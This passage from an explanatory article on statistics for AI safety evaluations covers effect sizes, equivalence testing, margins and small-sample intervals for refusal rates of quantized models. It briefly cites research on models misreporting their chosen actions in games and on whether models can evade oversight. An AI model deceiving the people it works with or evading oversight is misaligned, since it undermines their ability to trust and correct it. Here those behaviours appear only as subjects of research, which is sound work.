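| Claude Opus 4.7, direct to manipulation | 37.6% to 66.2% | +28.6 points | 0.58 | medium |
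| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct to manipulation | 0.0% to 1.1% | +1.1 points | 0.21 | small |

An h of 1.92 is about as large as effects get in this kind of research, and going from one refusal in three to refusing everything is clearly a big change. GPT-5.5 changed by 33 points under the coach framing and Claude Opus 4.7 by 48 under the political one, yet GPT-5.5 has the larger h because it ended at exactly zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from no refusals to about 13 in 1,200 responses, which counts as a small effect, as would a fall from 50% to 40%.

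If the DeepSeek figures had been rates of harmful responses instead of refusals, they would describe a model that went from never giving dangerous instructions to giving them about once in every 90 requests. The change would still be labeled "small", as would any rise from zero to about 1%, whatever the responses contained.

An effect size also describes only the outcome measured. The coach framing did not change Grok 4.3's refusal rate (h = 0.00), because the model refused nothing under either framing. But it did change how often the model produced fallacies without naming them, from almost every time under the direct framing to almost never under the coach framing. For that outcome h is 2.79, the largest value in the study. Kanke leaves open whether naming the fallacy makes the output less harmful.

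Claude's h of 1.03 comes from refusal rates averaged over the three fallacies, which also hides large differences between them. Calculated separately from Kanke's rates, h is about 0.4 for personal attacks (which Claude mostly refused already), 1.4 for pointing to others' wrongdoing and 1.9 for changing the subject.

### The same number with different labels

Researchers use different labels for the same effect size. Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in South Africa on a 30-question physics test. They used the same formula for h but called values from 0.2 to 0.5 moderate and values of 0.5 or more high. On one question, 60% of the American students and 31% of the South African students were right, a "high" difference with an h of 0.59. Claude's rise from 37.6% to 66.2% is almost the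 same size in both percentage points and h, but Kanke called it "medium". Kanke also called DeepSeek's h of 0.21 small, while a physics question with the same h was classed as moderate.

Both schemes are reasonable readings of a loose convention. Comparing only the words is misleading, for instance in a literature review that counts how many studies found "at least a moderate effect".

Fixed cut-offs also produce odd labels near the boundary. Naylor and colleagues label one question "high" with an h of 0.50, but to three decimals the value is 0.494, which belongs in the lower category. Two other questions, with values of 0.23 and 0.32, are labelled negligible in one of their tables and moderate in another. Both have an adjusted p value of 0.17 in the first table, so they may have been labelled negligible there because the difference was not significant. If so, the column appears to describe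 size but also reflects significance, and readers can't separate the two.

In their study of internal activations, Aoki and colleagues found that 45 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant, but they describe all the effects as small because every d and h was below 0.5. That label seems to be much of the basis for their conclusion that the practical impact is limited and that current models may be less able to evade oversight than earlier work had suggested. They then repeated the experiment with a prompt that disclosed how the score worked, and the largest h was 0.49. Depending on the starting rate, an h of 0.49 corresponds to a change of 6 to 24 percentage points, and a 24-point shift in a model's answers from feedback alone would be hard to dismiss.

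Their other argument, which doesn't depend on calling the effects small, is stronger. The effects appeared mostly in one model and one of the three datasets, so they don't look like a general ability.

### Graded scores and Cohen's d

Some safety tests don't score responses as simply safe or unsafe. A judge (a language model that scores responses) might rate each one from 0 for clearly harmful to 1 for fully safe, and the evaluator then compares average scores. The usual effect size here is Cohen's d:

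d = ( mean₀ − mean₁ ) / SD,

where SD is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In the textbook version it is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. With equal group sizes, the analyst averages the two variances and takes the square root. For groups of n₀ and n₁ scores, Aoki and colleagues give the standard error as √( (n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁) + d² / (2(n₀ + n₁)) ).

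The same difference between two models' average scores can give very different values of d, depending on which standard deviation is in the denominator. Suppose one model has an average safety score of 82% and another has 80%. Scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 38 points, because most responses are either clearly fine or clearly bad. Then d = 2 / 38 ≈ 0.05, far below the threshold for small. Now suppose the evaluators run the whole test several times on each model and treat each run's average as one data point. If these averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, then d = 2 / 0.5 = 4, five times the threshold for large.

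The first value compares the difference between the models with the variation among responses, and by that standard the models are nearly indistinguishable. The second compares the same difference with how much the overall average varies between runs, so it indicates how reliably someone could tell the models apart from one complete run of each. If that variation is bell-shaped and d = 4, a run of the better model would score higher more than 99% of the time. This is useful information about detectability, but readers who see "d = 4, a very large effect" will think the models' responses differ greatly.

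The run-to-run version of d also depends on the number of test items, which an effect size, unlike a p value, should not. If the variation between runs comes from independent randomness in each response, using four times as many items halves the run-to-run standard deviation, so d doubles from 4 to 8 even though the models have not changed.

#### The paired form

When both settings answer the same items, an analyst can subtract the two scores on each item and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Statisticians usually write this form as d_z. If both settings have the same spread, it relates to the ordinary d by

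d_z = d / √( 2(1 − r) ),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. At r = 0.5 the two forms agree. As r approaches 1, d_z grows without limit.

The same formulas apply to the company's yes-or-no results, where d, d_z and h are all 0.11 because the correlation is close to 0.5. If the variant had lost 15 refusals and gained none, d_z would have been 0.18, and if it had lost 45 and gained 30, d_z would have been 0.08, but the drop, d and h would have stayed the same. d_z is the paired test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size, so multiplying 0.114 by √500 gives the paired z score of 2.55. It is therefore suitable for planning a paired study but not for measuring how much safety has changed.

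*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows how far the two forms can diverge. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 language models fill in a workplace questionnaire as if they were particular employees, using the profiles of 100 real people. They then changed one field in the profile, such as gender or whether the person was a manager, and ran the questionnaire again. They expressed the shift in answers as a d_z, and also divided the same shift by the standard deviation among the 263 people who had answered the real survey.

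| Field changed | Average d_z | Average shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 |

By Cohen's labels, the effect of changing someone's role is large in the first column and just short of medium in the second. The choice of measure also affects how the models compare with people. Among the real employees, managers and non-managers differed by 0.46 standard deviations on average, about the same as the models' shift of 0.49 on the common scale. Comparing the models' d_z of 1.07 with the human figure would wrongly suggest that the models exaggerate the difference more than twofold, as a stereotype might.

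Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the gap to the denominator of d_z, which is the standard deviation of the shifts. A model that moves every respondent by about the same small amount has almost no spread in its shifts, so its d_z is large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z on gender, 0.40, but its answers moved by only a tenth of a human standard deviation. They recommend that bias audits report the shift in human standard deviations. A safety evaluator has no human sample but can similarly divide the shift by the item-level standard deviation of the reference setting.

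They also measured d_z when nothing had changed, by repeating the same questionnaire. The average was about 0.09 rather than zero because they averaged absolute values, so positive and negative differences couldn't cancel out. Seven of the 37 models stayed below this baseline on gender. Any report that averages absolute effect sizes over many tests needs a similar baseline, since its average will be above zero even for two identical models.

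#### The small-sample correction

In small samples d tends to come out too large. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out a correction in 1981, and the corrected value goes by the name of Hedges' g:

g ≈ d × ( 1 − 3 / (4(n₀ + n₁) − 9) ).

With 500 items per setting, the correction changes d by less than a tenth of a percent. With five runs per model, it reduces the d of 4 in the example above to a g of about 3.6. The estimate remains uncertain even after the correction removes the bias. With five runs each, the standard error of d is about 1.1, so the interval would run from roughly 2 to 6. The correction also doesn't address the choice of denominator, so a g calculated from run averages is as easy to misread as a d.

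### Standardized sizes or raw rates

The best argument for standardized effect sizes is that they allow comparisons across different scales. If one judge scores harmfulness from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100, a rise of 0.3 on the first is hard to compare directly with a rise of 6 on the second. Dividing each rise by its own standard deviation puts both in the same unit. Someone combining a dozen studies that all use different scoring schemes has few alternatives.

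However, d is less comparable across tests than it looks, because the standard deviation depends on the test items as well as on the model. A 2-point (0.02) fall in the average score gives d = 0.05 on a test with a standard deviation of 0.38, but d = 0.2 on a more uniform test with a standard deviation of 0.10. The same loss of safety therefore counts as "small" on the second test and falls below that threshold on the first. The argument for standardizing also hardly applies to safety rates, because benchmarks that count safe responses already share a unit, the percentage point, even if they differ in how dangerous their requests are.

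The second argument is planning, which is what Cohen designed these measures for. To detect a given h with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two independent samples needs about 15.7 / h² items. That is 392 for a small effect and 63 for a medium one. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, planned their study this way. They had 18 models play simple two-player games in which a model could misreport to the other player which action it had chosen. Before collecting data, they preregistered a target effect size of 0.3, which they describe as small to medium, and 80% power. The calculation gave 138 trials per condition, which matches h = 0.3 in a one-sided test. They ran 144 so that every ordering of the prompt would appear equally often.

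They chose 0.3 because they had no strong expectation about how large the effect would be. This is the situation for which Cohen offered his conventions, and it is hard to fault them for using one. The choice still has consequences that the number doesn't reveal. If a model misreported its action in 50% of trials in one condition, an h of 0.3 would be a change of 15 points. If it never did so in one condition, the same h would mean a rise to only about 2%. An evaluator who knows the approximate starting rate should decide which drop in points would be worth detecting and then convert it to h. Evaluators usually do know it, because someone has already tested the model in its reference setting. (The formula is for independent samples. A paired test also depends on how many items are discordant.)

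Most safety rates lie near 100%, where a drop in points can look deceptively small. A third argument for h is that it reacts more strongly to changes in this range, but the risk ratio shows their importance better. When a rate falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, a manager learns more from "ten times as many harmful responses" than from "h = 0.14".

Raw numbers are better than Cohen's h for comparing safety rates. The company can report 30 harmful responses out of 500 requests for the original and 45 out of 500 for the variant, along with the drop of 3 percentage points in the safety rate and the ratio of 1.5 between the harmful response rates. It needs both the drop and the ratio, because the drop shows how many more people will receive a harmful response and the ratio shows how much the model has changed. Readers can calculate h from the counts but can't recover the counts from h. Labels such as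 "small" add nothing here, and they may do harm if a reader takes "small" to mean "acceptable", which can only be judged against a margin declared in advance.

Graded scores are harder to interpret because a fall of 0.02 on a judge's scale has no obvious meaning. The effect size d can help if the evaluators state its denominator and report the raw averages beside it. They could also have people read a sample of responses and agree on the score below which a response is harmful. Counting the responses below that score in each setting would then replace the averages of 82% and 80% with two rates that the company can compare in percentage points.

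## Showing that a drop is too small to matter

If the company wants to keep its quantized variant, it has an incentive to run a small test. With 100 requests instead of 500, the same 3-point drop gave a p value of 0.45, so the company could have announced "no significant drop in safety". The fewer requests it sends, the more likely it is to get that result, even if the variant is much less safe.

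A significance test assumes no change, and when data are scarce it usually fails to reject that assumption, even if there was a change. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result. He points out that no study can show an effect is exactly zero. But a study can rule out effects large enough to matter, if the researchers have said how large that is.

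### The margin and the two tests

Suppose that before running the test, the company sets a margin of 2 percentage points, the largest drop it would accept as unimportant. It then swaps the hypotheses by assuming that the two settings differ by at least 2 points and checking whether the data contradict this. Having little data now makes it harder for the variant to pass.

An equivalence test does this in both directions. The usual form is two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. One rules out a drop as large as the margin and the other rules out an equally large gain. For an observed drop D with standard error SE and a margin m, the settings count as equivalent if

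(D − m) / SE < −1.645 and (D + m) / SE > 1.645.

For the company, D is 3 points and the paired standard error is 1.18. The first value is 0.85, far above −1.645, so the data don't rule out a 2-point drop in safety. The second value is 4.25, so the data easily rule out a 2-point gain.

Both conditions hold exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end of the margin. The true difference can't lie beyond both ends at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%. The company's 90% interval is 3 ± 1.645 × 1.18, or 1.1 to 4.9 points, and most of it lies outside the margin.

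A non-inferiority test requires only the first condition, that the upper end of the 90% interval for the drop is below the margin. This suits most safety decisions, because a company worried about harmful responses has no reason to reject a variant for refusing more harmful requests.

Equivalence matters when an error in either direction would mislead someone. For example, an evaluator might test a cheaper quantized copy of a model and publish the result as the original's safety rate. That result would also be wrong if the copy were safer than the original. A large gain can also be a warning sign, since a damaged model that returns empty replies may score as very safe. Lakens notes that the two bounds need not be symmetric, so the company could accept a drop of up to 2 points and a gain of up to 5, and read some of the responses if the gain might be larger.

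### Four possible results

An evaluator who tests both for a difference and for equivalence can get four results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows how often each one occurs in practice. He collected published item-by-item results for compressed models and their originals, which gave him 1,707 paired comparisons, each on one benchmark or part of one. They measure accuracy, not safety. He ran McNemar's test and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin on each pair, and his published totals imply these counts:

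| | Shown to be within 2 points | Not shown to be within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Difference detected | 11 (0.6%) | 379 (22%) |
| No difference detected | 110 (6%) | 1,207 (71%) |

A difference that is both detected and within the margin is real but too small to matter. Detecting one usually takes a very large test. Kübler and colleagues used more than 25,000 questions to detect a 0.29-point drop in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which would be within even a 1-point margin.

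The lower left cell, with only 110 comparisons, is the best result for anyone who wants to use the compressed model. The lower right cell was by far the most common result, and there the test was too small to show either a difference or equivalence. Treating "no difference detected" as proof of equivalence would therefore have been justified in only 110 of 1,317 cases.

The company's result belongs in the upper right cell, where a difference is detected but not shown to be within the margin. In this cell, the interval either lies entirely beyond the margin, which shows that the drop is too large, or includes the margin, which leaves the question open. The company's interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points and includes the 2-point margin, so the company knows that safety fell but not whether it fell by more than 2 points. With the same data and the same p value of 0.017, the company would have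 concluded that the drop was too large if it had declared a margin of 1 point, and that it was acceptable if it had declared a margin of 5 points.

Testing more requests would settle the question, but perhaps against the variant. If the drop stayed at 3 points, the lower end of the interval would rise above 2 points at about 1,900 requests. With 5,000 requests, the interval would be 2.4 to 3.6 points. Until the question is settled, the company should keep the original model, because it's the variant that has to meet the standard.

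*Conditional equivalence testing* proposes testing for a difference first, and testing for equivalence only if the first test finds no difference. For safety it's better to run both tests every time, because otherwise a tiny drop that a large test detects never gets the equivalence test and looks as bad as a serious one. The paper also notes that researchers usually choose their sample size for the first test alone, which may be one reason so many comparisons end up in the lower right cell.

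### How many requests a margin requires

The required sample size depends on the discordance rate, p_d, the share of items whose outcomes differ between the two settings. If the true drop is zero, the paired standard error for n items is √(p_d / n).

To pass a non-inferiority test, the observed drop has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. The observed drop also varies by chance, and there is an 80% probability that it will be no more than 0.842 standard errors above its true value of zero. The margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, and solving for n gives

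n = p_d × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m².

With the company's discordance rate of 7% and a 2-point margin, this is 0.07 × 6.18 / 0.0004, or about 1,082 requests. Because the margin is squared, halving it to 1 point quadruples the number to about 4,330.

For an equivalence test, the company would need more requests, about 1,499. The test can fail at either end, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% at each, and 0.842 becomes 1.282. Singh uses 0.842 for equivalence tests, but the formula that Lakens gives uses 1.282. With 1,082 requests, an equivalence test would succeed only about 60% of the time, even for a variant exactly as safe as the original. Singh's numbers are correct for non-inferiority tests, and the table below labels them that way.

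| Benchmark (accuracy) | Median discordance | Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Equivalence, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

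MMLU needs nearly three times as many questions as GPQA, although GPQA is harder. The number needed depends on how often compression changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across all his comparisons, Singh estimates that two independent samples would need 4.2 times as many items as a paired test. Pairing makes a smaller difference for the company, which would need about 1,740 requests per model without it.

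None of these numbers applies to refusals, so a safety team has to measure discordance on its own pair of models. Discordance can vary widely between models. Abbas and colleagues tested small models on 520 harmful instructions, and quantization changed the score on about 4% of the instructions for SmolLM2-135M and about 18% for Gemma-3-1B. At those rates, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would need roughly 680 instructions for SmolLM2-135M and 2,730 for Gemma-3-1B.

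The company's 500 requests were too few. A variant exactly as safe as the original would have failed the non-inferiority test about half the time and the equivalence test more than nine times in ten. Even the figure of 1,082 is optimistic, because it assumes a true drop of zero. If the true drop is 1 point, only 1 point of room remains below the margin, and the requirement rises to about 4,300. It grows without limit as the true drop approaches the margin. *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* gives a medical example in which two blood glucose analysers are expected to differ by 0.2 mmol/L and a difference of 0.5 mmol/L is acceptable. The test needs 30 samples, but by the same formula it would need only 11 if the expected difference were zero.

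Evaluators also have to record results so that they can be paired across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of where extended reasoning fails in language models, tested equivalence on averages from three runs. It had results for 5,000 individual problems but had not linked them across conditions, so a paired test was impossible. Its margin was 5 points, the same size as the difference it treats elsewhere as meaningful. A margin should be smaller, because otherwise a model can pass with a difference just short of one that matters.

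### What developers claim about compressed models

Singh also checked whether developers who call a compressed model equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original give readers enough to judge the claim. Using rules he fixed in advance, he found 17 such claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. He later removed one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in the source. None of the remaining 16 declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was always a measured result, not a limit chosen beforehand.

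None of the 16 papers released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, so outsiders can't run a paired test on those tasks. Three released such results for other tasks.

The evaluations themselves were mostly large enough. Singh could assess the size of 11, using discordance rates borrowed from similar models, and ten had enough items for a 2-point margin. Those ten would also meet the stricter requirement for an equivalence test. The exception, from the paper that introduced the quantization method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. Even 1,838 could be enough if the discordance rate were slightly lower. The developers may well have been right about their models, and many could have supported their claims by declaring a margin and publishing a file of results. The sample is small, and Singh doesn't offer it as an estimate for the whole field.

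Two accuracy scores can be close even when many answers have changed. Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%, while the median net difference in accuracy was 2.2 points. The median ratio of changed items to net difference within a comparison was 3.9. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of those.

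That ratio depends on the length of the test, so it is not a fixed property of compression. If two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of the items, chance alone typically produces a net difference of about 1.7 points on 200 questions but only 0.2 points on 14,000. Many of Singh's comparisons use few items, so part of the net difference is noise. The rate of disagreement is still informative, because it determines how many items a test needs.

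In a separate experiment, Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ, another method that stores weights at 4-bit precision. Both use a sample of ordinary text to decide how to round the weights. He drew five random samples, gave the same ones to both methods, and tested four models on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. On MMLU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AWQ led by 4.7 points with one sample and GPTQ led by 1.8 with another.

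Three of the five reversals came from GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and the gap between the methods was mostly within the noise. The two on MMLU are stronger evidence because they are based on 14,042 questions. Averages over all five samples were more stable. Singh measured only accuracy, but the experiment suggests that passing a non-inferiority test for safety is evidence only about the quantized file tested, and that repeating the quantization with different text produces a new variant that needs its own test.

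### Choosing a margin

The 2-point margin in the example is a common choice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses it as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and adds that 2 points mean something different at a 98% baseline than at a 70% baseline. For the company, a 2-point drop would raise the share of harmful responses from 6% to 8%, an increase of one third. For a model that is 99.9% safe, the same drop would produce 21 times as many harmful responses.

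A relative margin avoids this. The company could require that harmful responses rise by no more than a quarter, whatever the starting rate. The cost is a much larger test when the original is already very safe:

| Safety rate of the original | Allowed drop | Requests for a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1.5 points | about 1,900 |
| 99% | 0.25 points | about 20,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.025 points | about 200,000 |

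The first row uses the company's discordance rate of 7%. The other rows assume that the two settings never fail on the same request, so some overlap would reduce the numbers. Even so, few teams could run as many requests as the last row lists. A team with a very safe model may have to accept a looser relative margin, or write harder requests on which the original fails more often.

An absolute margin makes more sense when the concern is the total number of people harmed. Suppose the company expects a million harmful requests a month and decides to accept at most 5,000 extra harmful responses in exchange for the savings on hardware. If its test requests resemble the real ones, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and the test needs about 17,300 requests. To set the margin this way, the company has to state how much extra harm it would accept for the savings. Since the company gets the savings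 and other people bear the harm, those people should take part in the decision too.

Some of the extra responses may be far worse than others, so counting them is not enough. A 2-point drop in 500 requests is a net loss of 10 refusals. If 50 of the requests are about weapons and all 10 losses are among them, the refusal rate for weapons requests has fallen by 20 points, while the overall drop has only just reached the margin. The company should therefore set separate, tighter margins for the most dangerous categories and include enough requests in each to test them.

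Small drops can also add up. A company might quantize a model, then shorten its system prompt, then switch providers, and accept a drop of just under 2 points each time. After three changes, the model could be almost 6 points less safe even though it passed every test. Comparing each new version with the original instead of the previous version prevents this.

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made a very different choice when they compared language models' scores on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For puzzles they had translated directly, the English score was between 2.7 points lower and 5.0 points higher than the Korean one across 12 models, and they declared the two languages equivalent within a margin of 10 points. They chose this margin in advance, based on the design of the benchmark, which sorts puzzles into difficulty levels by whether a reference model scores within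 10 points of a target. On the puzzles with matching items in both languages, McNemar's test found differences for four models, but all were 4.8 points or less and so within the margin.

A ten-point margin is reasonable for Choi and colleagues' question, which was whether language matters as much as difficulty level. They also say that equivalence within this margin doesn't mean equal accuracy. The margin would be far too wide for safety. The company's variant would pass easily, and in a large enough test, so would a variant whose share of harmful responses had risen from 6% to 15%.

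### Whether margins are arbitrary

Nobody can prove that 2 points is the right margin and 3 is wrong, so critics can fairly object that the conclusion depends on a number somebody picked. Calling a drop "negligible" without stating a margin also depends on such a number, but readers can't see it. If a paper declares its margin, readers can challenge it or compare the published interval with a margin they prefer.

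Evaluators can report results at several margins, so that readers who find the main one too lenient can see how much the conclusion depends on it. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely the answers of ten models matched expert reference answers. Eight models had similar scores, and all 28 pairs among them were equivalent within the main margin of 5 points. Of those pairs, 24 were still equivalent within 3 points.

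Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect that their sample gives them enough power to test. In safety work, this would let a company get a looser standard by testing less. At 7% discordance and 80% power, an equivalence test could support a margin of about 3.5 points with 500 requests and about 7.7 points with 100.

Researchers can also report the smallest margin that the data would have passed, instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, does this to remove the researchers' discretion. The smallest margin is the estimated drop plus 1.645 standard errors, which is 4.9 points for the company. It is harder to manipulate than a margin chosen to fit the data, but the company still has to decide whether a drop of 4.9 points is acceptable.

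Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call such a number an exclusion bound. They tested whether giving an older and a newer version of a judge model the same facts narrows the gap between their scores. The facts changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. They report this as a limit on the effect's size and don't declare the effect negligible. If the bound is wide, the study is inconclusive.

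It is easy to mistake a measured difference for an acceptable one. Singh first applied the 2-point margin he had registered beforehand, and only the GPTQ paper had too few items. He then reread his rules and used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin. For ten days, his published audit listed four claims with too few items. He withdrew that analysis because a measured result is not a limit that anyone had agreed to accept. When he went back to the 2-point margin, again only the GPTQ paper had too few items.

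The company can therefore say that its data exclude a drop of more than 4.9 points. It can call the variant "equivalent within 5 points" only if it chose that margin before the test, because an evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to show equivalence.

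## Why small samples mislead

Suppose the company had sent only 20 harmful requests to each model, using a different list for each. The original gives no unsafe responses and the variant gives three. The safety rate has fallen from 100% to 85%, and Cohen's h is 0.80, right at the threshold for "large". But three failures could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for two small separate samples, asks how often all three would land on the same model if both were equally safe:

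p = 2 × C(20,3) / C(40,3) = 0.23.

The usual interval for h contradicts this, but it is wrong because the approximation behind its formula fails when one count is zero. It runs from 0.18 to 1.42, which excludes zero and so seems to show a real drop. The interval would exclude zero even if the variant had given only two unsafe responses (0.02 to 1.26), although Fisher's test gives p = 0.49 for that result. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, but the less conservative mid-p version still gives 0.12 for three unsafe responses against none.

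### Intervals for small counts

The standard interval for a single rate has the same problem. The original gave no unsafe responses to 20 requests, so its standard error is zero and its interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 requests can't prove that it never fails. The interval for the variant's unsafe rate starts at an impossible −0.6%.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how well this approximation holds for small tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained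 it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short.

The average shortfall of 2.5 points across all true rates understates the problem for safety rates, which usually lie near 100%, where the standard interval is least accurate. If a model is 99% safe, a test with 100 items finds no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then contains only the value 100%, which is wrong. Across repeated tests of this size, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 500 items, it still does so only about 87% of the time.

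Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate, so it never collapses to zero width. With observed rate p, n items and z = 1.96, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The Bayesian interval starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After k unsafe responses in n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it because it is usually wider than necessary.

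| 95% interval for the unsafe rate | 0 unsafe in 20 | 3 unsafe in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 30.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 16.1% | 5.4% to 36.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 3.2% to 37.9% |

The last three rows differ far less from one another than from the first. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding from its own simulations. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, though it fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The paper describes the extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval as a modest drawback. The extra width seems worth accepting when a developer promises that a harm rate is below some limit, because the promise should hold whatever the true rate is. The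 Wilson interval is good enough for describing or comparing models.

Newcombe's older method combines the two Wilson intervals to give an interval for the difference between two separate samples. In the 20-request example, that interval runs from a 4-point rise to a 36-point drop. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval here too, especially for paired results, where every other method they tried was inadequate in small tests.

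Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, partly disagrees. He also warns against bootstrap intervals in small tests, but reports that a Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results, apparently Bowyer and colleagues', gets worse beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that their method draws 10,000 candidate values before using the data, and fewer of these fit as the data become more precise.

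Another option for paired results is the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of items before applying the ordinary paired formula. This barely changes the result for the company's 500 requests, where the interval for the drop moves from 0.7–5.3 points to 0.6–5.3. But if both models refuse all of the same 20 requests, the ordinary paired interval is 0 to 0, which would pass an equivalence test at any margin. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −12.6 to 12.6 points.

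There is no sample size at which the standard interval suddenly becomes safe, and Bowyer and colleagues decline to name one. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, a limit he describes as only loosely based on his simulations. In safety tests, the number of unsafe responses is a better guide to whether the standard interval is safe to use than the number of items. An evaluator who sees only a handful of unsafe responses should use one of the better intervals, even in a test with thousands of requests.

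### Exaggerated drops

A small test usually misses a real drop in safety, and when it does find one, it makes the drop look too big. Suppose two models have true safety rates of 94% and 91%, and a company tests each on a separate list of 100 requests. The standard error of the drop is 3.7 points, so an observed drop has to exceed about 7.3 points to be significant. The test detects the true drop of 3 points only about 12% of the time, when chance pushes the observed drop far above the true one. Any significant estimate is therefore more than twice the true drop, and the average one is three times the true drop.

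| Requests | Power | Smallest significant drop | Average significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per model, separate lists | 12% | 7.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 500 per model, separate lists | 44% | 3.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 500, same list | 72% | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000, same list | over 99% | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |

(These figures use the bell-curve approximation, a true drop of 3 points and, for the shared lists, the company's discordance rate of 7%.)

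Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 100 teams each ran the smallest test in the table, about 12 would find a significant drop, averaging 9 points. If the other 88 didn't publish, readers would conclude that quantization lowers safety by 9 points. A team that repeated one of the published tests with another 100 requests per model would probably find no significant drop and might dismiss the first result as a fluke, even though the drop is real.

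The company's own result may also overstate the true drop. If that drop were only 1 point, the company's test with 500 shared requests would detect it about 13% of the time, and the statistically significant estimates would average 2.9 points, almost exactly the 3 points the company observed. The interval from 0.7 to 5.3 points includes 1 point, but readers tend to remember the 3-point estimate.

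Evaluators should choose the smallest drop they care about before the test and calculate power for that drop. Calculating power afterwards from the observed drop makes the test look more powerful than it was, because small tests tend to exaggerate drops that reach significance. If a small test does find a significant drop, the evaluator can run a second test on new requests and estimate the size of the drop from those alone. This second estimate has no winner's curse as long as the evaluator reports it regardless of the result.

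### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a test may find none. If the true unsafe rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 500 requests produce no unsafe responses, the unsafe rate is probably below 0.6%. With only 20 requests, the upper limit rises to about 14%.

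To rule out an unsafe-response rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs 299 requests with no unsafe responses (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). If one response is unsafe, it needs 473 requests in total. With no unsafe responses, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 requests, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

When failures are rare, comparing two models' failure rates is much harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of several public tests to detect a drop in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%, using separate samples and a one-sided significance test. Kaur is the sole author and works at APIsec Research Labs, but her figures are easy to check with the usual formula for two proportions.

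| Test | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 23.9% |
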